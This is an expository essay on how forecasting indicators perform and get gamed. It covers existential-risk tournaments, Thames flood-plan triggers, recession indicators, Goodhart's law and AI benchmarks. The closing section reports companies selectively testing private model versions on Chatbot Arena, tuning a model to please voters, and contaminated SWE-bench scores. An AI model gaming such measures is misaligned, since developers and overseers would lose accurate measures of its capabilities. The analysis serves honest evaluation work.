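### How early questions have turned out

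The disagreement study followed a larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of these questions had closed, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the results with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

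| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every row. The four results are not independent, because faster progress in language models lies behind all of them. The combined ratio favouring the experts' picture of AI progress is therefore probably much closer to that of a single row, between 2 and 4, than to the 65 or so that multiplying the four ratios would give. It also concerns how fast AI improves, not whether AI will kill everyone.

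Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts had also expected faster change in the other field, where it made them more accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

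The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views of the risks by 2100. But the organisers had chosen most of these questions for their subject matter and had not measured how informative they were, so more informative questions might still separate the two camps by accuracy.

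Most of the questions from the conditional trees close in 2030 or later, so nobody yet knows whether participants will update as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking them again in 2030. In the meantime, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer new questions about AI roughly every month. Repeated surveys give a dated record of how the experts' views change, which they cannot rewrite afterwards. But the options still limit what experts can answer. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, so an expert who expects less progress than the slow scenario cannot say so.

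### When the criteria miss the point

In 2025 traders on the betting site Polymarket traded well over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's invasion. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket with matching trousers, and several news organisations called it a suit. Under the rules, a consensus of credible reporting would settle the question, but the rules did not define a suit, so Howard's clairvoyant could not have answered without asking what counted as one. After a dispute, the people who vote on contested results for the site chose "no". Anyone who had used the question to find out whether Zelensky was giving up his wartime dress would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

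More precise wording can also lose part of the original idea. The conditional-trees report prints the experts' ideas beside the final questions, so a reader can compare them. The question about people shut out of accounts and elections began as an expert's fear that an AI would put large numbers of people on something like a blacklist, and that the response would be inadequate. The writers defined "large numbers" carefully. For voting, they required that AI systems stop at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, after noting that about 2.5 percent of American adults already cannot vote because of criminal convictions. But they left out the inadequate response, so if a bank's faulty fraud filter froze the accounts of 1 percent of a country's people for a year, the question would resolve "yes" even if the government banned such filters afterwards.

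Another expert imagined that by 2026 AI systems would be helping to develop AI and might, for example, replace the human writers of academic reviews. The final question required any two of three things: three review articles "generated solely by AI systems" in reasonably good journals, three commercial apps written solely by AI, or a survey in which most leading mechanical engineers say they could not do their research without AI. Three articles would fall far short of replacing the human writers of reviews. The survey condition could be met only if someone paid for a survey. The word "solely" also allows the same excuse as the critic's poems did, because a person will nearly always have typed the request.

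When an idea depended on judgment, the writers often put it to a vote. The question about germs resolves "yes" only if at least 60 percent of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists think an extinction-level pathogen is or will be feasible within 70 years, and at least 30 percent think one could cost less than $5 million. Votes can be counted even when nobody can define the thing voted on, so voting could work for claims about quality or taste, though the result depends on who sits on the panel.

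The writers also adjusted thresholds and dropped conditions so that no question was almost certain to resolve one way, because such a question has little expected information. Each of these changes may raise a question's score while moving the question further from what the expert feared.

### Letting machines write and check the questions

Writing questions by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents with web access 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. The agents drafted 14,073 questions in autumn 2025, and other agents checked each one for quality, ambiguity and whether anyone could find the answer. Removing weak questions and duplicates left 1,499, all due to close by the end of the year. Further agents looked up the answers in January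 2026.

A human forecaster checked 100 of the results. Three of the questions should have had no answer, which implies a rate of about 4 percent. The rate is roughly 8 percent on Metaculus, where people write the questions. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data from being published. In the other two, the source named in the criteria never published the figure. The agents gave the wrong result for four of the 100 questions.

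The agents had most trouble with events that did not happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would have heard, so a lack of news is enough to conclude that it did not. But the US Treasury could add five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list without much news coverage, and the agents got that question wrong because they searched the web and did not consult the list. Grabo similarly distinguishes a step that an adversary has not taken from a step that nobody has information about. Bosse and colleagues also noticed that when a large institution announces a plan and the question is whether it will act within three months, the answer is nearly always no. A forecaster who uses announcements as indicators could start from that base rate.

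A question can be easy to settle but not worth asking. Expert forecasters rated 149 of the machine-written questions and accepted about three quarters. They rejected 8 percent as ambiguous or flawed and another 17 percent as trivial or uninteresting.

The team also tested whether early questions improve forecasts. For 500 of its questions, an agent wrote three to five sub-questions meant to be informative about the main one, and another model forecast those first. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better), improved from 0.141 to 0.132. It improved in 94 percent of random resamples of the data. The agents researched the sub-questions two days after the main questions, so fresher news may explain a little of the gain. These questions closed within about ten weeks, and nobody has shown a similar gain over decades.

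### What a conditional probability leaves out

In the conditional-trees study, the experts thought extinction would be more likely if AI systems shut many people out of accounts and elections. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, found this surprising. He argued that such an event would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting, which could lower the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts may have doubted that this kind of harm would provoke a strong response. It added that in the disagreement study, the concerned group said a series of disasters in which AI killed many people would lower their estimate of the final risk, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

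A conditional forecast reflects both what an event would cause and what it would reveal. It describes what someone would believe after learning of the event, which can differ from what would follow if someone caused or prevented it. McCaslin and colleagues did not limit interviewees to naming causes. This does no harm for an observer, because a sign is informative whether or not it causes anything. A government that wants to act also needs to know what the event would cause. By paying to keep joint exercises going, it can prevent the cut that the alliance forecaster watches for, but this will not restore the allies' trust and will make her indicator less useful.

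The method also assumes that people hold the probabilities they report. Suppose someone gives a final outcome a probability of 1 percent and an early event 20 percent, and says the outcome would have a probability of 10 percent if the event occurred. These numbers imply a 2 percent chance that both happen, which is more than the outcome's total probability. Forecasters in the conditional-trees study often made this mistake at first, and the survey software flagged it and prompted them to revise. The revised numbers were consistent, but the software could not check whether they matched how the forecasters would change their forecasts if the event occurred.

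A stronger objection is that people may not have a single probability to report. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not chance. It illustrates the difference with a six-sided die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and CSET would report both figures, which it calls belief and plausibility. An expert who says 17 percent may likewise have evidence that supports only a wide range.

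Probability ranges would make the scores less precise, since a question might score 1 percent or 20 percent for the same person. A forecaster could still choose indicators by discarding events she considers equally likely under either hypothesis and keeping those whose ranges under the two hypotheses do not overlap. She could not rank the questions in between, but the samples in these studies are too small to rank them reliably anyway.

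## Track records of signposts in planning and of economic leading indicators

The forecasters in the conditional-trees study had to guess how an early event would change their forecasts, and most of their questions are still unresolved. Planners and economists have watched some of their indicators for decades, so they can count how often a signal came before the event they feared and how often nothing followed.

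### Signposts for a plan's assumptions

Around 1990, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method to help the US Army plan for a distant and uncertain future. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar asks which of a plan's assumptions could fail, rather than how likely the plan is to succeed. These include assumptions the planners have forgotten they are making.

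The method has five steps. Suppose a small country relies on an ally's fighter aircraft for its air defence. First, its planners write down what the plan assumes, for example that the ally will keep its aircraft at a local base. Second, they pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning a plausible event could break them. Third, they choose signposts for each of these assumptions, such as a debate in the ally's parliament about closing bases abroad. Fourth, they look for shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, such as offering to pay more of the base's costs. Fifth, they look for hedging actions, which would help if the assumption failed anyway, such as training more of the country's own pilots.

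A signpost shows that an assumption is in doubt but does not commit anyone to a response. It becomes a trigger when planners add a threshold and an action agreed in advance, such as "if the ally withdraws a third of its aircraft, we order air-defence missiles".

### How early a trigger has to come

Dutch water researchers have made triggers central to a method called adaptive pathways. A pathway is a sequence of measures, each of which works until conditions reach a tipping point. For instance, raising a dyke may be enough for half a metre of sea-level rise, after which the country needs a barrier. Planners do not have to know when the sea will reach that point, but they have to start the next measure early enough to finish it in time.

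Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how to find the date for the Thames. Planners estimate when the indicator will reach the threshold, subtract the time that planning and building will take, and then move the date earlier to allow for uncertainty. If the indicator rises at a steady rate, the trigger is

trigger value = threshold − (rate of rise × years needed to act).

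Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town's walls will protect it until the sea is 400 mm higher than today, and that a barrier takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 8 mm a year, it will reach that threshold in 50 years, so the town must decide within 20 years. The trigger for the decision is therefore a rise of 400 − 8 × 30 = 160 mm. If the planners think that 10 mm a year is possible, they have only 10 years, and the trigger falls to 100 mm. If the sea rises faster than about 13 mm a year, it is already too late to build the barrier.

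An error of 1 mm in the yearly rate moves this trigger by 30 mm, so the planners need to notice quickly if the rate changes. This is hard because sea level also varies from year to year. Wind pushes water towards or away from the Dutch coast, and the tides strengthen and weaken over a cycle of about 18.6 years. As late as 2018, the official Dutch monitoring report found no significant acceleration. In 2023 Iris Keizer and colleagues at the Dutch meteorological institute allowed for both effects in the records of six tide gauges. They concluded that the acceleration had begun in the 1960s and that the wind and the tidal cycle had masked it.

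A rough calculation shows why the delay is so long. Suppose the yearly sea level scatters around its trend by about 30 mm, and the rate of rise doubles from 2 to 4 mm a year. If each year's scatter is independent of the next, it takes about 22 years of new measurements for the new rate to differ from the old one by two standard errors, the usual minimum for calling a change significant. If correcting for the wind halves the scatter, it takes about 14 years. In the town with the 30-year barrier, either delay would use up much of the time available.

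### The Thames plan and its ten-year review

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes when a high tide threatens to overtop the city's walls. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, published a plan for the estuary up to 2100. According to Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world*, the planners first asked at what water levels the present walls, and then the barrier, would stop giving enough protection, rather than starting from a climate forecast. They then put together sequences of measures to deal with each level.

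This made the plan less dependent on the forecast. The planners first tested their routes against an extreme rise of 4.2 metres in the highest water levels by 2100, later cut this to 2.7 metres, and put the most likely rise at 0.9 metres. The revision refined the plan but did not change its near-term recommendations. None of these depended on the worst case, so new information about it was of little value for those decisions.

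The Environment Agency checks the plan's indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. Its first full check, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), grouped 27 measures under ten indicators. The table gives some of the findings.

| Indicator | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level at Southend | Rose 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018, against 1.4 mm a year from 1911 to 2018 | Close to the rate the plan had assumed |
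| River flows | 93 percent of those analysed had increased over 30 years, perhaps by chance | Collect more data |
| Walls and embankments | 97.5 percent met their target condition, down from 98.6 percent five years earlier | Repair the rest first |
| Barrier closures | No significant increase in the yearly number | Keep counting, and model future closures |
| Forecasts of high tides | Almost all accurate to within 0.2 metres over five years | All must be that accurate by 2040, or some walls must rise sooner |
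| Public attitudes to flood risk | None, because the pandemic stopped the survey | Reschedule the survey |

Frequent closures leave the agency less time to maintain the gates, and the barrier becomes less reliable if closures average more than about 50 a year. Raising the walls upstream would reduce closures by allowing the barrier to let higher tides through. But the yearly count is a very noisy indicator. The barrier closed five times or fewer in all but eight of the years up to mid-2020. Three years account for 94 of its nearly 200 closures, and one of them, the stormy year from mid-2013 to mid-2014, had 50. A planner who treated that year as the trigger would have called for higher walls decades too early.

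Even so, the deadline for raising the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050 before any of the plan's indicators had crossed a threshold. The agency had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise, and a new analysis of past data gave a higher starting level for ordinary spring tides. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, add that a simulation of future closures accounted for years when the tidal cycle peaks. The limit on closures had also changed from the 70 a year that Ramsbottom and Reeder used. The planners therefore acted on a forecast of their indicator, because waiting for a clear rise in the count would have left too little time.

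The deadline for choosing how to replace or upgrade the barrier also moved, from 2050 to 2040, but for a different reason. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* says the earlier date leaves enough time for planning and approval before construction. The new system still had to be working by 2070, so in the formula the years needed to act rose from 20 to 30, while the threshold and the rate stayed the same. According to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the sea-level record gave no reason to change the 2070 date.

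That date may not hold. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The gates were closing more often than expected, according to Greenwich Wire's (2026) summary of the report. The engineering body IET gives the expected cost as at least £20 billion. If the work still takes 30 years, the last safe date for a decision is between 2020 and 2030. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, last updated in December 2025, still gives 2040.

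It is hard to say how well the plan's triggers work. Regular reviews have let the agency change its dates while keeping the planned heights of the walls, as adaptive pathways are meant to allow. But nobody will know for decades whether 2050 was the right year. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018), some of whom have worked on such plans, quote another group's finding that very little research has evaluated how useful the method is to its users.

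### How economists chose leading indicators

Recessions happen more often than new flood barriers are built, so economists can compare many signals with what followed. When the American economy fell into recession in 1937, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the private National Bureau of Economic Research which statistics would show that the recession was ending. Two of the Bureau's economists, Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns, compared 487 statistical series with the dates of past revivals. They looked for series that had turned upwards at about the same interval before each revival and moved smoothly enough to make a turn recognisable. In 1938 they published a list of 71 series and named 21 of them as the most trustworthy, including the length of the manufacturing working week and share prices.

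Mitchell and Burns chose their indicators almost entirely by how well they fit past data. In 1947 the economist Tjalling Koopmans attacked their later work as "measurement without theory". He argued that without an explanation of why one series moves before another, nobody can tell whether it will keep doing so after the economy changes.

Such a search can also pick out series that succeeded by luck. Suppose a worthless series has an even chance of turning upward shortly before any given revival, and a researcher checks it against eight revivals. The chance of a perfect record is 1 in 256, so about two of 487 worthless series would have one. Mitchell and Burns reduced this danger by requiring more than well-timed turns, but a researcher who picks the best of several hundred candidates still can't fully trust its apparent success.

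### The noise-to-signal ratio

Later economists scored indicators on quiet periods as well as crises. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, examined sudden collapses in the value of a country's currency. They set a threshold for each indicator and treated any month in which the indicator crossed it as a signal. A signal counted as good if a crisis followed within 24 months and false otherwise.

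Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economist has 1,000 months of data from several countries.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 50 | 40 |
| No signal | 150 | 760 |

The indicator gave a signal in 40 of the 800 months that no crisis followed, or 5 percent, and in 50 of the 200 months before a crisis, or 25 percent. The noise-to-signal ratio is the first share divided by the second:

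(40 / 800) / (50 / 200) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

The noise-to-signal ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. A noise-to-signal ratio of 0.2 means a likelihood ratio of 5, so a signal raises the probability of a crisis from 20 percent to about 56 percent. The best indicator in Kaminsky and colleagues' data, with a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.19, was a real exchange rate far from its trend, which usually meant that the country's goods had become unusually expensive abroad. Exports and share prices also did well. A few series, including imports, had ratios above 1, so their signals were more common when no crisis followed than when one did.

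The ratio takes little account of missed crises. If the economist raises the threshold until only four signals come before a crisis and one does not, the ratio improves from 0.2 to about 0.06, even though the indicator now gives no signal in 196 of the 200 months before crises. The right threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Counting months also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If each crisis contributes 24 months, the 200 months in the middle column come from only eight or nine crises. Signals in neighbouring months mostly repeat one another, like the five newspaper stories about a single cut in exercises.

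Researchers soon had a chance to test the system on new data, when currencies collapsed across Asia in 1997. Berg and Pattillo (1999) asked how well three models proposed before the crisis would have predicted it. Two were of no use, and the third, the system of Kaminsky and colleagues, gave forecasts that were somewhat informative but not reliable. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*, extended the same system and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well, though it had several weaknesses. These results are modest but useful to forecasters, and a study of a single crisis could not have produced them.

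### The recession that did not come

Three well-known indicators, including the Leading Economic Index and the yield curve, pointed to a recession in the United States between 2022 and 2024. The Leading Economic Index descends from Mitchell and Burns's list and combines ten series, such as new factory orders and building permits. The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes it each month. The yield curve compares interest rates on government loans of different lengths. Investors normally earn more interest on a ten-year loan than on a three-month one, and the curve is inverted when the long rate falls below the short one.

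The economist Claudia Sahm devised the third, which signals when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year. She meant it to show that a recession had just begun, not to predict one. It was a trigger in the planners' sense, designed so that the government could send people money automatically.

| Indicator | When it pointed to recession | Earlier record |
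|---|---|---|
| Leading Economic Index | Mid-2022 to early 2024 | Fell before earlier recessions, though its makers have changed its components to fit them |
| Yield curve (ten years against three months) | Late 2022 to December 2024 | Inverted before all eight recessions from 1969 to 2020, with one false alarm in 1966 |
| Sahm rule | From August 2024 | Gave a signal early in every recession since 1970 |

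The Conference Board dated its recession forecast, so anyone could check it. In summer 2022 it expected a recession around the turn of the year. In spring 2023 it moved the expected start to the middle of that year, and in autumn to the first half of 2024. In February 2024 it announced that its Leading Economic Index no longer signaled a recession.

No recession followed. The American economy grew by nearly 3 percent in 2023 and again in 2024. The National Bureau of Economic Research, where Mitchell and Burns worked, has a committee that dates the start and end of recessions. By the middle of 2025, it had declared none since the brief one of early 2020. The committee has announced the start of every recession within about a year since it was formed in 1978, so by then it would almost certainly have announced one that began between 2022 and the middle of 2024.

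The three failures were not independent, so they are weaker evidence against leading indicators than they seem. The Leading Economic Index includes an interest-rate spread, so it partly repeats the yield curve, and a critic should not count the two as separate failures.

Not every forecast based on these signs did badly. In May 2023 a Federal Reserve Bank of New York model based on the yield curve gave about a 70 percent chance of a recession a year later. At those odds, no recession should follow three times in ten, so only a series of such forecasts can show whether 70 percent was the right figure.

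### Why a good fit to the past fails later

The yield curve had one of the best records in economics for predicting recessions, but that record covered few inversions. Even if only 80 percent of inversions led to a recession, the chance of eight successes in a row would be about 17 percent. The last success is also doubtful, because the 2020 recession that followed the 2019 inversion came from a pandemic that investors could not have foreseen.

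The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for estimating the reliability of such a record: add one to the successes and two to the trials, then divide. Before 2022 the yield curve had given nine signals, eight of them good, for an estimate of 9 / 11, or 82 percent. After another false alarm, the estimate is 9 / 12, or 75 percent. With so few cases, true rates from about 48 to 94 percent would still fit the record reasonably well. The yield curve is therefore a weaker indicator than many people thought, but not useless.

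Statisticians revise their figures after publishing them. Early estimates showed American output falling in both of the first two quarters of 2022, which many people treat as the definition of a recession. In September 2024 the government revised the second-quarter fall to a small rise. A forecaster has only the early figures to work with, so testing an indicator on the revised ones uses information that nobody had at the time.

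Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch measured this effect in 1991. They forecast industrial production using the values that the US Commerce Department had first published each month for its leading index. The index had looked useful in earlier studies that relied on the revised series, but its forecasts were much worse with the original figures. Part of the difference came from corrections to the data, and part came from the department repeatedly rebuilding the index with components and weights that fitted past recessions.

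The Thames planners had a milder version of the problem. A better analysis of old tide-gauge records lowered their starting level for extreme storm tides and raised their starting level for spring tides. These corrections could have moved deadlines in opposite directions even if sea levels had matched the predictions exactly.

Indicators can also mislead when circumstances change. After the pandemic, Americans shifted spending from goods to services. This hurt factories, which have a lot of weight in the leading index, without dragging down the whole economy. The yield curve inverted partly because the Federal Reserve had raised short-term interest rates quickly and investors expected it to lower them once inflation fell. In the past, inflation had often fallen because of a recession, but this time it fell without one. The Sahm rule is based on the assumption that unemployment rises mainly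 because of layoffs. In 2024 much of the rise came from newcomers to the labor force, many of them immigrants, who were still looking for work, and Sahm said at the time that the signal probably overstated the danger.

Each explanation is a new reason the indicator might appear when no recession is coming, which lowers its likelihood ratio. But economists offered similar reasons to ignore the yield curve in 2006, a year before a severe recession began. A forecaster who hears that "this time is different" should ask what the speaker would have said when earlier signals appeared.

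### What a track record adds

A track record covers every month, including the hundreds when nobody was worried, so it includes the false alarms that case histories leave out. A history of the 2007 recession would make the yield curve look reliable, but the full series also includes its false alarms in 1966 and 2022.

A claim about a single event cannot have such a track record, because filling in the economist's table requires watching the same kind of outcome occur, or fail to occur, many times. London has about 700 high tides a year, so the Environment Agency could check the accuracy of some 3,500 forecasts against actual water levels. It cannot do the same for a forecast of when the Thames Barrier will need replacing, because there is only one barrier and the sea will reach the critical level only once.

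The claim that taste remains human resembles the barrier more than the tides. If machines ever acquire taste, in whichever sense a forecaster chooses, they will presumably do so once, so she will have no earlier instances from which to count hits and false alarms. She can look at how similar claims about other skills turned out, but she has to decide which skills are similar. She can also score the smaller predictions that the claim implies, as the agency scores its tide forecasts, but a good score supports the claim only to the extent that those predictions depend on it.

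## How indicators are gamed

Gaming an indicator means changing its value without changing the thing it should show. Hospitals, armies and AI companies may change what they do once someone judges them by a number, whereas the tide at Southend is the same whether or not the Environment Agency bases a decision on it. Gaming can make a good track record misleading, because the record may come from years when nobody had a reason to distort the figure.

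### Two laws from the 1970s

In the early 1970s the amount of money in an economy seemed to move predictably with incomes and interest rates, so central banks tried to steer the economy by setting targets for the money supply. These relationships soon broke down, and Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown was most severe for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, partly as a joke, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

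*On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes a comparison across several developed economies in which each country's targeted measure of money behaved differently from its untargeted ones. The oil shock of 1973 might also explain the breakdown, but it would not by itself explain that difference.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented an idea similar to Goodhart's law at a conference in 1974. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he wrote that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law concerns only the statistic, while Campbell's also covers harm to the activity it measures. One of Campbell's examples was a school programme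 in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the test, so the scores stopped measuring learning and the lessons got worse.

### Four ways a proxy fails

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, only one of which requires anyone to cheat.

The mildest form of gaming is selecting on noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Some of those players will be tall but play badly. Any score that is partly luck has the same problem. If luck accounts for half of the variation in test scores, someone who scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. A selector who knows how noisy the test is can correct for this with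 Bayes' rule.

A proxy can also fail when people push it beyond the range in which it worked. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* treats this failure as harder to anticipate than noise, because the relationship may change sharply with little warning.

Indicators fail in a third way when people act on a correlate that is not a cause. An imaginary conversation published by Lancaster University describes policymakers who notice that wedding ring sales correlate with marriages, and marriages with births. They restrict ring sales to slow population growth, but couples marry without rings and have children anyway.

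The remaining mechanism is manipulation by an adversary. The French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. According to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the form depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. Unless such gaps are very rare, a search for the highest score will tend to find cases where the score is far above the true value.

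Gaming lowers the likelihood ratio of a recorded success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-run hospital meets a target with probability 0.8 and a badly run one with probability 0.1, a ratio of 8. If 40 percent of the hospitals that would have missed the target record a success anyway, the probabilities of a recorded success rise to 0.88 and 0.46, and the ratio drops to about 1.9. A recorded failure keeps its old ratio of about 0.22, because gaming removes the same share of failures from both groups. A bad result on an indicator that people game upwards can therefore still be strong evidence.

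### Hamlet ratings in Vietnam

In 1967 American officials introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System to estimate how much of South Vietnam's countryside the government controlled. Each month, American district advisers rated more than 12,000 hamlets on 18 indicators of security and development. Overall grades ran from A (most secure) to E, with V for hamlets the communist Viet Cong controlled.

In late 1967 officials announced that about 67 percent of South Vietnam's population lived in relatively secure places, meaning those graded A to C by the Hamlet Evaluation System. Weeks later the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese army attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive, and the figure fell to about 60 percent. In November 1968 the allies made the grades a target, with a campaign to raise about 1,000 contested hamlets to at least grade C by the end of January 1969. By 1970 the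 system rated more than 90 percent of the population relatively secure.

The advisers were grading progress they were partly responsible for. Most stayed for a year or less and depended on interpreters and on Vietnamese officials who had their own reasons to report success. The percentage also rose when villagers fled contested hamlets or troops moved them to secure ones, even though the government had gained no territory. Moving people changes a correlate of control without changing control itself, which is the same mistake as restricting wedding rings.

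Some of the improvement was real, because the Viet Cong had suffered heavy losses in 1968. South Vietnam's defeat in 1975 does not prove the grades were false, since North Vietnam's regular army won with tanks and artillery, which the system was not designed to track. But nobody can now say how much of the rise came from better security and how much from generous grading.

In 1970 officials revised the system to give the advisers less discretion. Advisers now answered factual questions, such as whether the hamlet chief slept in the hamlet at night. A computer combined the answers using a version of Bayes' rule, with weights that the advisers did not see.

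### The four-hour target in England

In the early 2000s the British government required English hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. It published hospital ratings, and managers who did badly could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent between April and June 2004, although more people were coming.

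Bevan and Hood also collected evidence that hospitals gamed the four-hour target for emergency department waits. In March 2003 the government judged hospitals on a single week, and about two thirds of departments told a British Medical Association survey that they had taken temporary measures that week, such as hiring extra staff or cancelling routine operations. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when they came in. Others put trolleys in a corridor and reclassified them as beds. Researchers who plotted how long patients stayed found a sharp peak just before four hours.

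The peak may result from staff rushing or misrecording patients, but it would also appear if staff worked harder as the deadline approached. The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye compared the actual pattern of waiting times with the smooth one they would expect without a deadline. They estimated that the target had shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced deaths among them by about 14 percent. Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) looked for several harmful side effects that critics had predicted and found no evidence of them.

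A gamed target can still improve the thing it measures. A government choosing between a gamed target and none should compare the two, which critics of gaming often fail to do. A forecaster, however, needs to know how much emergency care has improved. Waits clearly fell, but the drop from 23 to 5.3 percent probably overstates how much.

### AI leaderboards

AI developers advertise their positions on public rankings, so they have strong reasons to raise them. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

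*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that AI developers could test several private versions of a model at once on the ranking site Chatbot Arena without having to publish them all. The paper, whose researchers include staff of the AI developer Cohere, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main site and 16 more on its ranking for vision models. A developer that publishes only its highest-rated version is selecting partly for luck. Suppose, for illustration, that the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest-rated one will typically appear about 20 points better than it is.

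The audit also cites rapid turnover at the top of the ranking, where OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both arrived on 4 March 2025. Simulations showed that private testing could produce such turnover, but fast progress at competing companies could too. The turnover is therefore weaker evidence than the counts of private versions.

A developer can also tune a model to please voters. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which people could not download, ranked second on LMArena. The released version ranked 32nd when the site tested it. Fresh votes would correct for a lucky rating, but they would not have exposed this problem, because voters did prefer the experimental version.

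Scores can lose their meaning even if nobody intends to game them. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair 500 real faults from open-source Python projects and checks each repair with tests the model cannot see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting the score. The company had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and 59.4 percent of them had serious flaws. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

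About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If no model could pass those without having seen the answers, the highest score possible without that help would be about 84 percent, and the best reported score was already 80.9. Models could pass some flawed problems, however, if the answers were in their training data. OpenAI tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. Those 31 would be worth 6.2 percentage points on the full test, about as much as the best score had risen in the preceding six months.

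OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified seems less likely to be self-serving because OpenAI had helped create the test and used its own model as an example of the fault. The research group Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### A dispute before the yardstick exists

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way for companies to limit their own progress. Developers would agree on levels of perplexity and other measurements that they would not pass until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

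Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at that level would typically give the correct next token a probability of about one half.

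OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 of its models, all measured on the same withheld text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The measure is appealing partly because it captured this acceleration, while many benchmarks have become too easy to show progress.

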